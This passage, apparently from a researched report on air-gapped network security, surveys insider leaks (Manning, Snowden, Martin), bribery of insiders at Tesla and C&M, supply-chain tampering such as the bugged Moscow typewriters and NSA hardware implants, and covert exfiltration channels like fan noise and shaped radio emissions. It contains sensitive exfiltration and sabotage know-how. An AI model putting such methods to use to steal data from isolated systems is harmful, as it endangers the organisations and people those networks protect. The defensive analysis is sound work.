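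The operation stayed secret for years while the attackers had a trusted carrier. They later sent the worm through people they didn't control, so they couldn't choose where else it went. The air gap at Natanz didn't keep Stuxnet out, but crossing it without a trusted carrier probably exposed the operation.

### An older sabotage tool found in 2026

In April 2026 researchers announced they had found malware with a similar purpose, whose main parts date from the summer of 2005. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a worm that changed the results of high-precision calculation software. The name fast16 appears in files leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, on a list of other malware that the agency's operators were to leave alone. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have developed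 it.

SentinelOne could not say exactly which calculations the attackers wanted to spoil. Symantec's *Fast16* later identified them as simulations of nuclear explosions in two engineering programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. In the clearest cases, the malware acted only when a simulation involved high explosives and the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only under compression like that in an exploding bomb. Above that density, the malware lowered the calculated pressure, sometimes to as little as 1% of the true value.

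Like Stuxnet, fast16 could recognise its target and act without instructions. But it was built to spread less widely, copying itself only to computers on the same local network, which may help to explain why it stayed unidentified for two decades. Symantec found rules for up to ten different builds of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers kept learning which versions their target used. They seem to have added rules for one older build after those for a newer one. Perhaps the scientists had noticed strange results and gone back to a version they trusted, and the attackers then targeted that version too.

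Neither company has established how fast16 entered its target's network, or whether that network was isolated, so it can't count as another example of malware crossing an air gap. It spread within the network so that a scientist who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's infected computer would get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne notes that a check on a truly separate system would have exposed the sabotage. An independent check could also have helped at Natanz, where a simple speed or pressure gauge with no connection to the PLCs would have shown that the control room's screens were wrong.

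## People who carry data or malware across

The engineers who took Stuxnet towards Natanz in 2009 and 2010 probably did not know what they were carrying, and it is unclear whether van Sabben did. Other people have carried data out of isolated networks on purpose. Someone who already has permission to use such a network saves an intruder most of the work, because that person can copy a file and carry it out without needing a zero-day or a worm.

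### Different carriers, different controls

A control that stops one kind of carrier can be useless against another.

| Carrier | Example | Controls that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of the attack | A contractor with an infected laptop | Scanning, one-way import devices, maintenance laptops that never leave the site |
| Breaks a rule for convenience | The person who brought personal drives to the Japanese headquarters at Itami | Approved drives that are easy to get, computers that reject all others |
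| Steals for reasons of their own | An analyst who objects to a war | Narrow access, limits on copying, a second person |
| Takes a bribe | An employee who sells a login | The same limits, plus an easy way for colleagues to report approaches |
| Acts under threat | An employee whom someone is blackmailing | The same limits, plus help for people who come forward |

Background checks may turn away an applicant with large debts, but they don't stop an honest engineer from unknowingly bringing in an infected laptop. A hotline for reporting recruiters helps only when someone is being recruited, and no public evidence shows that anyone recruited Chelsea Manning or Edward Snowden, who were behind the two best-known leaks from classified American networks.

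Deceived people can belong in different rows of the table. The Chinese employee who plugged in a "customer gift" from a foreign spy agency knew nothing of the attack. Someone who passes documents to a supposed journalist knows this is against the rules, but not who will receive them. People under threat have a strong reason to keep quiet, especially if they would lose their job by coming forward.

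### Manning's discs

Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with legitimate access to the military's secret network. In 2010 she gave a large collection of classified files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. An Army appeals court decision, published by FindLaw, describes one of the thefts. She copied thousands of reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan onto a compact disc in a secure facility, took the disc to her quarters, and moved the files to her own laptop.

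Mother Jones' *Lady Gaga, National Security Threat?* (2010) reported that Manning had disguised a disc as a pop album and was accused of leaking videos and about 150,000 diplomatic cables. With a rewritable disc, she could bring music in and then replace it with files.

Manning hardly needed the disguise. Analysts routinely loaded music, films and games from Iraqi street markets onto the secret network, according to court documents described in Silicon UK's *Army’s Lax Security Highlighted In US WikiLeaks Hearing*. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the facility, testified that he deleted music from the shared drive whenever he saw it, but it kept reappearing. Nobody was punished. According to notes on the hearing published by Alexa O'Brien, the facility also had no security officer, and Army inspectors came only late in the deployment. Manning's supervisor told the court that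 "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day".

These habits exposed the network to both infection and leaks. A pirated film could have brought in malware, and someone who saw music discs every day had no reason to question a person carrying one out.

Manning described the leak to an online acquaintance, who went to the authorities. No technical control caught her. In October 2011 President Barack Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Snowden began copying files nine months later.

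### Snowden's copying

Snowden was a systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Dell. The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which is openly hostile to him. The committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The review is therefore better evidence of how he took the files than of why he took them.

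In July 2012 Snowden started downloading files in bulk with ordinary tools the NSA provided for administrators. He used his privileges to search other employees' network drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, which gave him access to files he could not otherwise open. One of these colleagues later lost a security clearance and resigned. Snowden collected the files on his own network drive, then removed them using a desktop computer whose set-up left a loophole in the agency's monitoring.

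In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where his post gave him access to more documents. His new desk had no computer of that kind, so he drove twenty minutes after hours to use his old one.

The committee put the number of documents Snowden took at about 1.5 million, from the NSA's internal network and a top secret network that the intelligence agencies shared. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than a tenth of 1% of them. Snowden has denied giving anyone the full collection.

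Snowden's large transfers triggered no alert because moving large amounts of data between servers was part of his job. A fellow administrator did notice that his network drive was much fuller than most and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA had also let people use removable media without a work reason, according to a passage of the review that Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden* quotes. Booz Allen reported Snowden to NSA security on 5 June 2013, when he failed to return from leave. The first newspaper article based on his documents appeared the same day.

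### Martin's hoard

Harold Martin stole for much longer and is not known to have given the material to anyone. Between 1993 and 2016 he worked for at least seven private companies that placed him at government agencies, and he held clearances up to the highest levels, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. From the late 1990s until August 2016 he took home secret digital files and papers and kept them in his house and car.

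*Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (Nextgov, 2019) reported that Martin once worked for the NSA's hacking unit. Fortune (2017) noted that when the FBI arrested him, he was working for Booz Allen, which had employed Snowden three years earlier. Prosecutors charged him with 20 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one.

It is uncertain how much material Martin took. Prosecutors first spoke of 50 terabytes but later lowered the figure significantly, according to NTD's *Ex-NSA Contractor Sentenced to 9 Years for Stolen Documents*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof he had shared any of it. But the material was much easier to steal from a car than from an isolated network, so the government often had to treat it as compromised and change or abandon programmes.

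Like Martin, NSA employee Nghia Pho took agency secrets home. He received 66 months in prison for removing "massive troves" of classified information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*.

### What became of the two-person rule

After Snowden's leak, the NSA started a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which eventually comprised 40 measures. One was a two-person rule: nobody should enter a data centre or machine room alone. A thief would need an accomplice or an inattentive companion. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal and the agency paired people at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two willing thieves. But colleagues don't choose each other at random, and they tend to trust each other. Several people at NSA Hawaii trusted Snowden with their credentials.

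The rule also covered server rooms, while Snowden had copied files over the network from a desk. It could stop an administrator from secretly plugging a drive into a server, but preventing a repeat of Snowden's theft would require controlling every transfer to removable media. The NSA allowed designated staff, called data transfer agents, to use such media, and another of the 40 measures was to reduce their number.

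The best evidence on how this went is a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*. The auditors examined seven of the measures and found that the NSA had implemented two effectively and two partially, including the two-person rule. They also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

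The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of data transfer agents failed. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the agency didn't know how many it had when it started, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. In early 2014 the agency made everyone apply again. It compared the number of applications with an old estimate that it could not support, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily for a year. An NSA official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks.

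The NSA replied that several layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk, and that no single measure could remove it. The auditors accepted that the campaign had reduced some risks.

The NSA left its two-person rule unfinished for years. In 2018 its inspector general reported that the agency had not implemented its plans for such controls, according to a news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. Defense One (2019) and Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, reported the same weakness. In all three years, the inspector general also found that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses. Outside auditors judged that the NSA's information security programme as a whole did not meet the government's definition of "effective" in May 2025, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual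 Report to Congress* (2025). That summary gives no separate result for the two-person rule.

Nobody has published evidence that the rule stopped a theft or that a thief got around it. Martin kept taking government secrets for three years after the campaign began, though not necessarily from the NSA. Requiring two people at a server room door would not have stopped him from carrying paper out of an office.

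### A million dollars for an insider at Tesla

People seeking access to company networks have offered employees money for help getting in. The two best-documented cases involve connected networks, so they show how people respond to an offer but not how well an air gap works.

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov messaged an employee of the carmaker Tesla, whom he had met four years earlier. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), he then flew to the United States, drove to Nevada and took the employee and two others on trips to beauty spots, paying for everything. At a bar on 3 August he told the employee that he worked for a group that would pay $500,000 if the employee put malware on the company's network, either from a USB drive or by opening an email attachment. The group would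 then steal data and demand a ransom for not publishing it.

The employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the US Department of Justice. Agents recorded the next meeting, on 7 August, where the employee, already working with the FBI, asked for the widely reported $1 million. The group later agreed. The employee also asked for $50,000 in advance. The group first refused, then offered about $10,000, then postponed the payment because it was busy with another victim. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021, according to the Associated Press's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021).

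The group planned to pay $250,000 for malware written for Tesla's network, and it needed the employee to describe how the network worked as well as provide access. An intruder attacking an isolated network would need such inside knowledge even more, as Stuxnet's makers did.

Kriuchkov claimed that the group had done this several times before, and that its first insider still worked for the victim three and a half years later. He also admitted that another attack had failed because of the insider. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so the successes may be invented. If even one is true, at least one company has had an insider like this without finding out.

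### A login for $2,700 in Brazil

C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's instant payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached João Roque, one of its IT workers, outside a bar in São Paulo and showed detailed knowledge of his job, according to the security company Bitdefender. Roque allegedly sold his login for about $925. Two weeks later he accepted another $1,850 to run commands on C&M's systems.

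On 30 June criminals used this access to steal money from at least six institutions. Police arrested Roque a few days later, and he told them he had sold his credentials, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. CyberInsider put the loss at about 800 million reais ($140 million), while LACNIC (2025), which manages internet addresses in the region, wrote of billions of reais. Investigators quickly froze around half of the money.

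By CyberInsider's figures, the thieves took more than 50,000 reais for each real they paid Roque. They could have offered him a hundred times as much and still kept nearly everything, so they could have outbid even a large pay rise. A better defence would have been to limit the damage one person's login could do, for example by requiring a second employee to approve unusual payments.

Roque could sell a password and let the buyers log in from elsewhere. A password for an air-gapped network is useless from outside, so an insider there would have to carry something in or out in person, with a greater risk of getting caught. Presumably fewer people would agree to this, and those who did would probably want more money.

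### Accept or report

A recruiter needs someone to accept before anyone reports the approach. Suppose the recruiter approaches people one at a time. Each person accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability b, or otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. The campaign ends at the first acceptance or report.

The first person accepts with probability a. The recruiter reaches a second person only if the first did neither, which has probability 1 − a − b, and so on. The chance of an acceptance before any report is therefore

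a + (1 − a − b)a + (1 − a − b)²a + ... = a/(a + b)

If 1% of the people approached accept and 10% report the approach, the recruiter has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of getting an acceptance before a report, and the campaign lasts nine approaches on average. People who refuse without reporting make the campaign longer but don't change the odds. If 0.1% accept and 1% report, the chance is still about 9%, but the campaign lasts 91 approaches on average.

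These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same odds, that a report stops the recruiter at once, and that there are always more people to approach. Small changes to these assumptions can matter a great deal:

| Situation | Accept | Report and stop the recruiter | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 10% | 9% |
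| Only five people have access | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| The recruiter chooses targets well | 3% | 5% | 38% |
| Security staff act on one report in ten | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Eight separate recruiters try | 1% each | 10% each | 53% |

Reporting an approach has the same effect as quietly refusing it if nobody acts on the report. Tesla's employee reported Kriuchkov within four days, and the FBI was recording him by the next meeting. The same report would have made little difference at an organisation that took a month to act on it.

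Recruiters can also improve their odds by preparing. The stranger in São Paulo had studied Roque's job, and Kriuchkov spent days on friendly outings before he mentioned malware. Until then, the employee could have reported only that an acquaintance was being generous. A recruiter can extend this stage for months, perhaps asking for a harmless favour first, and drop anyone who seems uncomfortable.

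The figure for eight recruiters assumes that a report stops only the recruiter who made the approach. This is realistic if the others stay abroad, as some of Kriuchkov's group apparently did, or if an AI system recruits people by message. But a sensible employer would warn its staff after the first report, which should make later recruiters less likely to succeed.

Someone who accepts a recruiter's offer may be an informer. Kriuchkov thought he was bargaining with a recruit while the FBI listened. In the original example, if one in five of those who report an approach then pretended to accept, the recruiter would meet two informers for every genuine recruit. That risk gives cautious recruiters a reason to avoid the method, and it may protect isolated networks better than the 9% suggests.

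The known cases, such as the reported approach at Tesla and the alleged sale at C&M, don't show what share of employees agree when approached. An approach that someone reports may lead to a trial and a press release, but a quiet refusal or an undiscovered success leaves no public record.

### Warning signs

The official review of Snowden's career lists many warning signs. A supervisor in his earlier job at the CIA recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about six months. The NSA never saw the record, because it checked the shared clearance database before the CIA had updated his entry. A routine background check in 2011 left out his CIA supervisors and gathered character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. In June 2012 he received a reprimand for an email quarrel with an NSA manager, and he began the mass downloads a few weeks later.

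The House Intelligence Committee treats the quarrel as significant, while Snowden has said his breaking point was an intelligence chief's testimony to Congress in March 2013. The downloads started eight months earlier, and that timing weakens his account but doesn't prove that the reprimand caused them.

Signs like these are much easier to interpret after a theft. Suppose an agency has 20,000 employees, ten of whom will steal secrets. If all ten quarrel with a manager first, but so do 5% of the honest employees, then about 1,010 people show the sign and only 1% of them are thieves. Investigating them all would take a lot of work and might give some honest employees a grievance. The NSA might not have acted on the CIA's record either, and the committee could not say whether the agency would have treated Snowden differently.

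Other signs were more closely tied to the theft. Snowden asked colleagues for their credentials, kept far more data than most of them, and returned at night to a building where he no longer had any work. Few honest employees do all of these things. But each fact was known to different people or recorded in a different log, and his job could innocently explain some of them. Software that looks for large transfers will often miss an administrator who makes them every day. The colleague who noticed Snowden's full network drive had a better clue, and could have asked a manager whether the task Snowden described was real.

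These cases all involve thieves who succeeded for months or years. If an agency noticed a warning sign and quietly moved someone to another job, the public would probably never hear of it, so these cases make detection look worse than it is. They still show that detection can fail for nearly twenty years, as it did with Martin, even at an agency whose work is finding other people's secrets.

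## Equipment that arrives already compromised

An isolated network runs on equipment bought from outside suppliers. If an intruder alters a device before delivery, the owner's staff carry it past the guards, plug it in and give it the access it needs, so the intruder doesn't have to recruit or trick any of them. An air gap blocks connections to other networks, but it doesn't keep out a device that was compromised before it arrived.

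### Factory, parcel and update

Tampering at the factory can reach every buyer of a product. A dishonest employee or altered design software could add a malicious circuit to a chip, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). There is little public evidence that spies do this. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips in server boards made for the American company Supermicro. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* called that story highly disputed but concluded from classified documents that the general danger was real.

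A newer claim has similar problems. In May 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that experts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". That August the US Federal Highway Administration advised scanning solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden cellular radios (TimesLIVE, *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure*, 2025), but pv magazine complained that the advisory didn't make clear which equipment was suspect. A manufacturer might include such a radio for remote repairs and not document it, but a plant that installed the device would still lose its air gap without knowing it.

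Tampering in transit affects only the chosen customer. The intruder has to learn of the order, get hold of the parcel, and send it on before anyone complains about the delay.

Software gives intruders a third opportunity, because staff at an isolated site have to carry in installers and updates. *Russian organizations targeted by backdoor masquerading as secure networking software updates* (Demidov, Kucherin and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes malware disguised as an update. A digital signature lets staff detect changes made after the supplier signed a file. It doesn't help if the intruder altered the file before then, or stole a signing key, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did.

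### The typewriters in Moscow

The best-documented case of altered hardware involves machines that had no network connection. From about 1976 to 1984, the Soviet Union spied on American diplomats through bugs in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes the case. The NSA's operation to find the bugs was called GUNMAN.

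A Selectric typewriter prints with a metal ball covered in characters. When a typist presses a key, small metal arms turn and tilt the ball to the right character, and each character needs its own combination of movements. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They hid a magnetic sensor, circuits and a radio transmitter inside a metal bar that ran along the machine. The circuits turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them in a short burst to a nearby listening post.

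Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters must have shared a code. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball doesn't move for them. NSA analysts concluded that the Soviets could still have recovered the text using probability. Encrypting a message before sending it gave no protection, because the bug had captured the words as someone typed them.

The Soviets transmitted at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz, in the same band as their television stations, to hide the signals among the broadcasts. They could also switch the bugs off remotely when inspectors visited. In 1978 American inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician X-rayed typewriters that year, but only around the motor and power switch, expecting any bug to draw its power there. Maneki explains that bugs then ran on batteries. By her dates, however, one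 typewriter with a mains-powered bug had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so the technician may not have examined that machine.

The Americans began a proper search only after a friendly government found a bug in its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the country as France and the device as a teleprinter. In 1984 the NSA replaced most of the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and took about 11 tons of it home, where about 25 people X-rayed it and compared the images with known standards. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside the bar. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had bugs. The NSA had given priority to the embassy's most sensitive offices, so the bugs had probably recorded important documents.

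The oldest bugged typewriter had been sent to Moscow in October 1976, nearly eight years earlier, but nine of the 13 Moscow machines had arrived in 1982 or later, four of them in January 1984. The FBI tried to find out who had used the typewriters but couldn't, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed records every two years. Maneki reports no sign that any American took part. Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit each one in half an hour.

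### What the NSA's own documents show

The NSA later intercepted deliveries itself. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article that has since become public, describes how the agency diverted servers and routers on their way to a target. Staff at a secret location installed "beacon implants" that would later contact the NSA, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The article ranks such operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit.

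In one case the equipment was going to Syria's state telecommunications company. After several months a beacon in it made contact, and the NSA gained access to records of who had called whom, and from where. But the Syrians had installed the equipment in their internet backbone, so the beacon had an easy route out. On an isolated network, the same beacon might never have made contact.

A hidden radio lets compromised equipment communicate across an air gap. The NSA's catalogue of spying equipment, which became public in 2013, includes COTTONMOUTH-I, a USB plug with a small radio inside. Schneier (2014) reproduces the entry in *COTTONMOUTH-I*, and it lists "air-gap bridging" among the plug's functions. Malware on the computer passes data to the plug, which transmits it and receives commands by radio. Fifty units cost $1,015,000, or $20,300 each. One version came permanently attached to a keyboard,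 so nobody would see an unfamiliar gadget in the port.

The New York Times reported in 2014 that such radio plugs could reach relay stations up to eight miles away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*. With a relay in range, an operator could try a command, read the answer and try another within minutes, instead of waiting for someone to carry a drive. An intruder with a radio plug has most of the advantages of a live connection, but has to get the plug into the building and a relay within range.

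It is unknown how often the NSA did this. The catalogue gives January 2009 as the availability date for COTTONMOUTH-I and names no target. It does mention use on "many target platforms" for another tool, which keeps implants working through restarts and upgrades, according to a passage from the German magazine Der Spiegel quoted in *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013). The COTTONMOUTH-I entry has no such line, but this doesn't prove that the NSA never used the device, especially as Der Spiegel described the catalogue as out of date.

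Press reports also gave large totals, which are easy to misread because they don't show how many computers had a hidden radio or how many were on isolated networks. The Christian Science Monitor's figure of about 100,000 computers covers spy software of all kinds. Der Spiegel's figure was 85,000, and MacDailyNews (2013) quotes Der Spiegel's statement that the NSA's hackers installed by far the majority over the internet.

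It is also unclear who helped the NSA. Der Spiegel found nothing in the documents to suggest that the manufacturers had supported it. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) reported that other documents pointed to clandestine agents who might intercept and alter equipment in the field.

The typewriters and the USB plugs both sent their signals from added transmitters. They are therefore weak evidence that spies use the laboratory methods in which malware makes an unmodified computer give off a signal, although they are sometimes cited as precedents. A purpose-built transmitter can send data further and faster than a component designed for something else, but someone has to install it, and an inspector can find it.

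### Attacks through "secure" USB drives

Some governments require staff to use approved USB drives that encrypt their contents. This protects the data if a drive is lost, but it also lets an intruder work out which product staff will carry onto isolated networks.

The spying group Tick used compromised secure USB drives to target air-gapped systems in South Korea. *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems*, a 2018 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malware that monitored a computer for one type of secure drive, made by a South Korean defence company. When someone plugged one in, the malware looked for a program hidden in a part of the drive that ordinary file software doesn't show, and ran it. It also wrote the computer's name and the time to the drive.

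The malware worked only on Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, although its timestamp was from September 2012, when newer versions had been on sale for years. Unit 42 took this as a sign that Tick was after isolated computers, which often run old software. But the researchers never obtained an altered drive or the concealed program. They couldn't tell whether Tick had tampered with the drives at the factory or afterwards, and the only source they found for the malware was an infected installer for a Japanese version of the board game Go. The report is good evidence of what Tick intended, but it doesn't show that the attack reached an isolated network.

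Kaspersky had more to examine in a second case, a long-running campaign against government bodies in the Asia-Pacific region that it discovered in early 2023 and named TetrisPhantom. According to Kaspersky's *APT trends report Q3 2023* (2023), officials there used a secure drive with an encrypted part for their files and another part for the program that asked for the password and unlocked them. The attackers inserted their own code into this program, so unlocking a drive on a new computer also started the malware. It collected files, copied itself to other drives of the same type and used them to reach isolated computers.

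Encryption didn't stop the malware, because once the user entered the password, the malware could read whatever the user could. Checking the program's signature before each use might have exposed the change, if the check ran on a clean computer. Kaspersky (2023) found few victims and no clear overlap with any known group. Kaspersky hasn't shown that any drive left the factory infected, and since the malware spread from computers to drives, it may have reached all of them after delivery.

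A year later, Kaspersky's *APT trends report Q3 2024* (2024) described the same weakness in a different product, a secure drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed. Someone had again altered the access program to steal files and infect more drives. The new code had little in common with the old, so a second group may have independently used the same method.

TetrisPhantom was still active in 2024 and may have been behind a recent campaign on ordinary networks. Kaspersky's *GoSerpent* (2026) describes attacks on government and diplomatic bodies in Southeast Asia that began in late 2025. The attackers installed a remote-control program called GoSerpent, then a tool that gathered documents into an archive. They returned in May 2026 with new tools and used stolen passwords to move the archive out through shared network folders. Noushin Shabab, Kaspersky's lead researcher on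 the case, thinks they waited so that the logs of the first break-in would be gone before the theft (Kaspersky, 2026).

Kaspersky suspects a link to TetrisPhantom because the victims and methods are similar, but hasn't confirmed it. The report mentions neither USB drives nor air gaps. If the two groups are the same, GoSerpent suggests they have the patience for the slow work of stealing files by USB drive.

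### What an owner can detect

Inspection works when the inspector looks in the right place and has something trustworthy to compare the equipment with. The NSA's X-rays in 1984 met both conditions, though the technician who found the first bug attributed the discovery to luck. The 1978 X-rays failed because they covered only part of each machine.

Spot checks are much less likely to catch an intruder who alters a single well-chosen device than one who alters many. Suppose an inspector had picked ten of the 44 returned typewriters at random and examined them perfectly. The chance of finding at least one bug would have been 81% with six of the 44 bugged, and 23% with only one bugged.

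Chips are harder to inspect than typewriters. *Two Countermeasures* describes how inspectors polish or etch away a chip's layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with those of a chip they know to be good. This destroys the chip, so an owner can check samples but not the chips that will be used.

Scanning for radio signals can expose a transmitter, but only while it is sending. Maneki thinks that detecting the bugs in the typewriters would have taken some luck even with newer equipment, because the bug had to be switched on, someone had to be typing, and the receiver had to be tuned to the right frequencies.

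An ordinary seal is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a device. The NSA sent intercepted devices on "with a factory seal", according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *NSA intercepts US-made Routers to implant surveillance backdoor*. The agency protected its own 1984 shipment to Moscow much more carefully. Staff took apart and X-rayed each item before it left so that they could check later whether it had changed. They used plastic bags that they believed nobody in the Soviet Union could copy, staples with microscopic markings, and sensors that recorded when light entered a trailer. Couriers travelled with the cargo.

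As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the seals worked, since the Soviets didn't know about the operation and may never have tried. Seals also depend on the people who open them. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and found that the man in charge of its secret keys had emptied them all out of their tamper-proof canister and was using the special plastic bags for fish bait.

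There is no comparable evidence on buying from several suppliers. Doing so would not have protected the embassy in Moscow if, as Maneki believes, the Soviets altered the typewriters at customs, which every supplier's goods had to pass through. It can also increase the risk of information being stolen. If each of four suppliers has a 5% chance of delivering an altered device, an owner who buys from all four has about a 19% chance of receiving at least one, and a spy may need only one. Using several suppliers helps more against sabotage, because a gauge from one maker can reveal false readings from another's controller.

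Buying a device from a shop without warning makes it hard for an intruder to know which one to alter. But the owner knows less about where the device has been, and the Japanese army's counterfeit drives show that an informal purchase can bring in malware that wasn't aimed at the buyer. The Soviet Union instead used simpler equipment and controlled its whole journey. It banned its staff from typing secrets on electric typewriters, sent manual ones to its embassies by diplomatic pouch, and kept them in sealed containers when they weren't in use.

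## How a computer can be made to signal without a network

The bugs in the Moscow typewriters needed a hidden transmitter, but an ordinary computer can leak secrets with no added parts. A spy can pick up the signals the computer gives off as it works, or use malware to shape them.

### Eavesdropping on stray signals

Rapidly changing electric currents produce radio waves, so every cable and chip in a working computer is a weak transmitter. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck published the first public paper on spying by picking up these waves. He used a modified television set and about $15 worth of equipment to reproduce the picture on a computer screen from tens of metres away. Screens of that time used a signal much like a television broadcast, so a television could display it.

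Governments had long been studying the problem in secret. TEMPEST, originally an American code name, now refers to both spying on stray signals and protecting equipment against such spying. The American and NATO standards for this protection stayed secret throughout the Cold War, according to *AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014). Today hobbyists can do what van Eck did. *TrojPix*, an article on the radio enthusiasts' site RTL-SDR, describes recovering the image on a distant screen as easy with simple tools and inexpensive receivers.

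Passive eavesdropping can work against an isolated network that nobody has infected with malware. But the eavesdropper sees only what the user displays on the screen, so they can't read a secret file that stays closed.

### Making the signal on purpose

Malware removes this limitation, because it can find the file and send it. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that software could turn a video cable into an AM radio transmitter by displaying calculated patterns on the screen. Three years later the programmer Erik Thiele published a program that used a monitor to play a tune on a cheap radio in the same room. The NSA's term for signals that an attacker deliberately provokes was TEAPOT, which appears in a document the agency partly declassified in 1999.

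All the experiments on sending data out this way assume that malware is already running on the isolated computer and that a receiver is within range. The receiver can be an internet-connected computer on the next desk, an employee's phone, or equipment that a spy has placed nearby, and it needs some way to pass the data on. To use an employee's phone, the intruder usually has to infect it too, or recruit its owner.

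### From a bit to a signal

Each method goes through the same five steps. Fansmitter, which Guri's laboratory introduced in 2016, is an easy one to follow:

1. **Bits.** The malware turns the stolen data into a string of ones and zeros.
2. **A quantity that software can control.** It runs the computer's cooling fan at one speed for a 1 and at another for a 0.
3. **A medium.** The air carries the sound of the fan across the room.
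4. **A sensor.** A phone's microphone records it.
5. **Decoding.** A program on the phone works out the fan's speed from the sound and turns it back into bits.

Fansmitter used the noise of a computer's fans to send data to a phone up to eight metres away, at no more than 900 bits an hour. It worked on computers whose owners had removed the speakers to prevent leaks through sound.

The receiver also has to detect when a message starts and whether it arrived intact. In *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), each packet began with eight bits in a known pattern, followed by 32 bits of data and eight bits for detecting errors, so a third of the transmission was overhead. Most of these channels run only one way, so the receiver can't request a damaged packet again. The sender has to repeat everything or add enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors.

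### Why distance and noise slow a signal down

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon found the highest rate at which any channel can carry data with practically no errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is that rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the signal uses. S is the signal's power at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise there, meaning everything else the receiver picks up in the same range. The base-2 logarithm is how many times 1 must double to reach the number in brackets.

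Measurements by Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, show what distance does. He made a computer's memory transmit by radio and measured S/N in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels multiplies the ratio by ten. Half a metre from the computer S/N averaged 38 decibels, a ratio of about 6,300. At seven metres it averaged 8 decibels, or about 6.3. Suppose, for illustration, that the signal has a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz:

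- At half a metre, C = 1,000 × log₂(6,301), or about 12,600 bits per second.
- At seven metres, C = 1,000 × log₂(7.3), or about 2,900 bits per second.

Noise lowers the limit in the same way as distance, by reducing the ratio of signal to noise. If another machine doubled the noise, the limit at seven metres would fall by more than a quarter, to about 2,100 bits per second. At half a metre it would fall by only 8%, because the signal there is much stronger than the noise.

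The formula sets no distance beyond which communication is impossible. With a signal a hundred times weaker than the noise, the same bandwidth could still carry about 14 bits per second. A sender can therefore reach farther by sending more slowly, so a claimed maximum distance is of little use without the rate at that distance. Real channels stay well below Shannon's limit, because reaching it takes much more elaborate coding than switching a fan between fast and slow.

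### Radio from a video cable and from memory

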